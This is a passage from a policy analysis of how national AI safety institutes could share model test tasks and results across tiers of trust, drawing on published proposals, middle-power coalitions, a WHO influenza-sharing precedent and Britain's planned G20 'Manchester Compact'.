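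The damage might still be modest, because the members already keep most sensitive findings out of the Network, so a larger group limited to public methods would look much like the present one. The greater loss would be to the Network's possible future work. Members that hope to test agents or unreleased models together would have to do so elsewhere, unless the Network created different levels of membership.

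CnAISDA's promises are difficult to rely on because its authority is unclear. Fu said the government had supported its creation, and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, has confirmed this. But it is unclear which ministry CnAISDA answers to or whether it can commit its own members. If CnAISDA agreed to keep a British test task secret, the British government would not know whether that promise bound the Shanghai laboratory, let alone the ministries above it.

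This matters less for work that involves no secrets. The Network has never required its members to be fully equipped, as Australia and Kenya show. A joint test of a Qwen model would be an easy way to find out how much cooperation is possible. Singapore, which has already worked with BAAI, and the Shanghai laboratory could both use Inspect to test the model on a set of public hacking challenges. Neither side would have to reveal a private task or an unreleased model, and the Singaporeans would soon learn whether their Chinese colleagues were willing to share complete transcripts, including those of failed attempts.

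## Proposals for sharing with different groups at different levels

Sharing private test tasks and results from unreleased models is harder than jointly testing a public model like Qwen. Most proposals for doing so divide governments or information into levels, so that the most sensitive material reaches the fewest people.

### Tiers of membership

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three tiers in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, shortly before the Network's first meeting in November 2024. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

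| Tier | Who qualifies | What they would receive | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI institute or equivalent | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Active work in everything the Network does, and help with running it |
| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety | Places in working groups, some shared resources, a seat without a vote | Work in the groups and relevant information |
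| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies | Places in particular projects, selected resources | Expert advice |

A small secretariat would organise the work. The most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold permanent seats, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation.

Core members would get everything the Network shares, which would not include unreleased models. Adan and colleagues advised against early access through the Network because the information is too sensitive to spread widely, developers may want to choose their testers, and the Network cannot make anyone comply. They also thought it might be best to keep methods for testing national security risks among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. The scheme therefore has an unofficial fourth tier above the core,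 which would probably closely resemble the Five Eyes.

The official tiers would look different. Singapore, which ran models in all three of the Network's joint exercises, would clearly belong in the core. Australia might have had to start as an associate because its institute was not yet fully set up in May 2026.

Adan and colleagues set entry requirements but no procedure for an associate to become a core member. An associate would presumably need a well-funded institute and strong cybersecurity, and the core members would have to accept it. But Adan and colleagues would also offer associate status to countries, such as China, that do serious safety work but that core members distrust for political reasons. Such a country could strengthen a weak institute but could do little about that distrust.

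Temporary projects come closest to giving participants a way to move up to a higher level of access. Adan and colleagues suggested trying out new participants in short working groups, so that core members could judge from experience whether to work with them again. The Network could turn this into a rule by admitting any associate that reproduces a published test result within an agreed margin and passes a security inspection.

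Small countries could also move up a level by working together. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African institute with enough computing power to evaluate the leading models. Kenya's neighbours could join the Network through a shared institute instead of each building their own.

### Levels of information

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information instead of countries. It proposes that before the British or American institute sends anything to the Network, it check whether the information contains a company's proprietary material and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or cause harm. If neither applies, the institute should share the information. If either applies, the institute should keep it out of the Network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Officials would decide unclear cases one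 at a time.

- **Share by default:** lessons from setting up an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
- **Decide case by case:** early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, and test results after a model's release.
- **Trusted allies only:** unreleased models, test results before release, company secrets, and reports of break-ins at AI developers.

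A test result moves from the most restricted level to the middle one on the day the developer releases the model. This timing suits AI better than the ten-year default for declassifying American secrets.

Detailed methods are the most awkward item to share. They can include the test tasks and techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. A new institute needs those techniques to run a decent test, but a criminal could use them to get dangerous behaviour out of a model.

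Thurnherr also saw a danger in sharing too much, even if nothing leaks, because institutes that all adopt one method may all miss the same problem. The Network's pilot supports this, since the three teams found the differences in their software only because they had first worked separately.

How widely a test can be shared also depends on its subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that even rivals could work together on evaluation methods with little risk of making AI more capable, because tests mostly measure a model rather than improve it. Tests of hacking ability are an exception, since they may require each side to reveal sensitive knowledge.

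It is less clear how developers would react to wider sharing. Thurnherr and Adan and colleagues feared that companies would give testers less if the results went to more governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues instead that companies will want institutes to share, because they won't want to arrange access separately for each one and undergo repeated tests that produce the same evidence. Both could be right, since a developer might welcome one test by two institutes it trusts but refuse a test whose results go to ten governments. The joint British and American tests of 2024 fit that pattern, and there is no public case of a developer accepting a larger group.

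### Cooperation among middle powers

Both tiered proposals assume that the United States wants to share. Other writers have asked what "middle powers" (influential countries without the strongest AI developers) could do if it does not.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) appeared nine days before the June export order. It describes two options for these countries: they can align with the United States or China, or they can coordinate with each other. It recommends strengthening the Network so that members can warn one another about threats and send rapid response teams across borders. Governments would also form groups with companies to share information about risks, and Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private talks between rival powers in a crisis.

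Chatham House accepted that alignment has advantages, since the next model as capable as Mythos will probably come from one of the two superpowers, but objected that an ally could still lose access when it mattered most. Events soon supported this objection. According to Axios, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, in late June, while the export order still kept them from using Anthropic's two newest models.

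Britain has already begun to coordinate. In April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as middle powers Britain would work with on AI security, Reuters reported. Britain has since made agreements with Germany and Canada.

But coordination mainly helps the middle powers share what they already know. They can pool tests of open-weight models and reports of attacks, but Britain cannot give France and Germany an American developer's secrets just because those countries want them. The Network is also a technical group that its founders did not design for political action, and the United States is a member.

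Some researchers therefore want these countries to build their own leading models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, argued that a partnership of mid-sized economies would give its members guaranteed access to its models and a say in how engineers train and control them. Sweden, for example, could contribute researchers and low-carbon electricity. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

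Joint ownership would remove the developer's veto over sharing, because the governments would be the developer. However, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledged that Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' AI computing power and that a large gap will probably remain through 2030. Even if the partnership succeeded, its members would learn little about the American and Chinese models that attackers may use.

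Other proposals concern rules rather than models. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers at a meeting in Ottawa suggested a new middle-power authority over AI companies. It also quotes an unattributed remark that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recommends common standards for who gets access to advanced models, how and when, because each developer now decides case by case. Such standards are a more modest goal, and they would at least give terms like the G7's "trusted partners" a fixed meaning.

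### Ways to share part of a test

Every tiered scheme needs ways to share part of a test without revealing the rest. An institute can write two sets of tasks of the same type and difficulty, then publish the method with one set and keep the other private. Partners run the public set on an open-weight model to check that they understand the method. If a new model later does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, its training data probably included the answers.

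The institute can also publish a digital fingerprint of the private tasks, a short code that is computed from the task files and changes if anyone alters them. When the institute retires the tasks and releases them, partners can compute the code again to confirm that these are the original tasks.

An institute that shares conclusions without transcripts has to give its partners some other reason to trust those conclusions. A useful summary would include the number of attempts, the success rate, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how sure the testers are. One outside institute could also read the transcripts on behalf of the others. If Canadian testers checked a British transcript and told Japan that the summary was fair, the developer would have to accept one more reader instead of nine.

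A partner can also run someone else's test and return only the score. Suppose Japan's institute has private tasks that test whether a model can break into Japanese banks, and UK AISI has access to an unreleased model. Japan sends the tasks to UK AISI, which runs them with the developer's permission and returns the score. Japan learns something about the danger to its banks without getting access to the model, but British testers see the Japanese tasks.

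A secure enclave could remove that last problem. It is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The developer would load the model, Japan would load the tasks, and only the score would come out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites work by the organisation OpenMined on enclaves for AI evaluation, and a proposal by Joe O'Brien and colleagues for an early warning system for dangerous capabilities.

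However, a score alone can mislead. A partner who saw only the scores from the Network's third exercise would have mistaken some faults in the virtual computers for a lack of skill. Returning a count of technical faults with the score would make it much more useful and reveal almost nothing secret.

Urgent dangers need a faster method, because getting permission to release the details can take days. Governments and developers could approve the wording of a standard warning in advance, with blanks for the type of system at risk, the immediate steps to take, and the time of the next message. Testers would then only have to fill in the blanks. But recipients would have to act without seeing the evidence, and they would probably stop responding after a few false alarms.

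### One finding in a three-tier scheme

Suppose UK AISI discovers that an unreleased American model can use a previously unknown flaw to break into a popular remote-access program, which employees use to reach their office computers from home. In this invented scheme, the inner tier consists of American, Canadian and Australian institutes whose staff have clearances and whom the developer has accepted. The rest of the Network forms the middle tier, and other governments and the public form the outer tier.

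UK AISI tells the developer and the maker of the program immediately. The other recipients learn about the finding in stages.

| Time | Inner tier | Middle tier | Outer tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The program's name, the full result and selected transcripts | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Day 2 | Results of a second test by CAISI | An urgent warning about this type of program, with steps to limit its use | General advice on protecting remote access |
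| Day 14, when a repair is ready | Proof that the repair stops the attack | The program's name, the repair and signs of a break-in | The program's name and the repair |
| Day 30, when the model is released | Any remaining results | Scores, the method and edited transcripts | A summary of the finding |
| One year later | Nothing new | The retired test tasks | A full report without working attack code |

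The hardest decisions come between day 2 and day 14. A hospital in Toronto and one in Nairobi may use the same program. Canadian officials know its name and can tell the Toronto hospital to disconnect it, while Kenyan officials know only that some program of this type is at risk. Naming it would help Kenya, but anyone who obtained the message would also know where to look for the flaw. But if criminals are already using the flaw, keeping the name secret protects very little, so the scheme should give the name to everybody at once.

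An inner member might also want to delay the repair so that its own spies could use the flaw. Fixed dates would make that harder, particularly if a government had to give the other inner members a reason for wanting more time.

This sequence depends on UK AISI having the model. During the White House hold in September 2026, the institute might never have made the discovery, in which case no arrangement of tiers would have helped.

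### Whether outer members would keep contributing

Defenders of tiers argue that they let secret and open work continue side by side. Close allies will exchange sensitive results whether or not the Network provides for it, so a formal scheme could at least entitle the others to a warning and, later, a summary. Adan and colleagues pointed out that sharing results keeps institutes informed even if only a few of them can test a model.

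The opposing argument is that the inner tier would attract the best staff and collect the best evidence. Institutes outside it would receive conclusions they could not check, and their governments would question why they fund them. The Network already shows some signs of this. For example, Singapore ran the tasks that Kenya's researchers had written. Formal tiers did not cause this, since the Network had none, and written rights might have helped Kenya ask for a larger role.

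Influenza research has a longer record. Since 1952, the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network of laboratories that track the virus. National laboratories collect samples from patients and send them to a few larger centres, which identify new strains and help choose which ones to use in vaccines. In the mid-2000s, the centres for human influenza were in the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan. Companies used the strains to make vaccines, which mostly went to countries that could afford them.

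By the end of 2006, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Around that time, its government stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's network. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had given the virus away but might have to buy the vaccine, and it expected that its people would struggle to get it in a pandemic. Without the samples, scientists elsewhere lost much of their ability to track how the virus was changing.

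The WHO's member states took until 2011 to agree on a remedy, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries are to share samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses quickly. Companies that receive the samples sign contracts that can commit them to supplying vaccines or medicines during a pandemic. Manufacturers that use the network also pay half of its running costs, initially about $28 million a year.

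Indonesia's withdrawal is strong evidence for the critics, because an outer member stopped contributing when it thought others were taking the benefits. But the remedy also supports the defenders, since the WHO kept its large centres and gave the other countries more in return for what they sent.

AI institutes would find it harder to strike such a bargain, because Kenya has no unreleased models to offer in the way Indonesia had viruses that the central laboratories badly wanted. The best thing Kenya can offer is probably evidence of how people misuse AI. If criminals try a new AI-assisted attack on a Kenyan bank first, American and British officials will want the details. Outer members could offer prompt incident reports and knowledge of local languages in return for early warnings and help with repairs.

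Contracts with companies are also limited because governments can override them. India halted most exports of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 when its own cases surged, although its manufacturers had promised doses to other countries. The American export order of June 2026 had a similar effect on access to Anthropic's models.

### The Manchester Compact

During its 2027 G20 presidency, Britain wants the group of large economies to agree on what Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) describes its four principles: people could step in when an AI system goes wrong, developers would report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers manage risks, and AI would be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

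Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of UK AISI, which is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget had added £500 million for projects that include testing advanced AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils from cyberattacks.

Eight of the Network's ten members, all except Kenya and Singapore, belong to the G20. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which have joined WAICO, also belong to the G20. The Compact could therefore bring countries from both organisations into one agreement without requiring the Network to admit China.

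The plan has been developing since at least September, when Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown, who used the G20 presidency after the 2008 financial crisis to bring governments together on stronger financial regulation. Britain would first have to win agreement on technical standards, despite American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within the British government.

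Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the effort needs both the United States and China. American support is doubtful. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said before a September 1 G20 meeting in North Carolina that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

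Britain could avoid part of this dispute by having existing institutes, rather than a new body, do the checking. The G20 cannot compel anyone, which may make an agreement easier to sign but weakens it afterwards. Stan noted that governments still cite the G20's agreed language when they act at home.

Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If these talks are slow, UK AISI could spend another year or more relying on developers' goodwill.

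Independent checks will probably be the hardest part to negotiate, because the American and Chinese governments would have to let outsiders examine their leading developers. Incident reporting should be easier, since Trump's AI task force already expects it of developers and the two governments have agreed to set up a safety channel.

The published aims do not specify which governments would receive the details of an incident. A full report might describe an unrepaired flaw, and few governments would send one to every G20 member. They could instead send a short warning to all members at once and give the technical details first to the countries whose systems were under attack.
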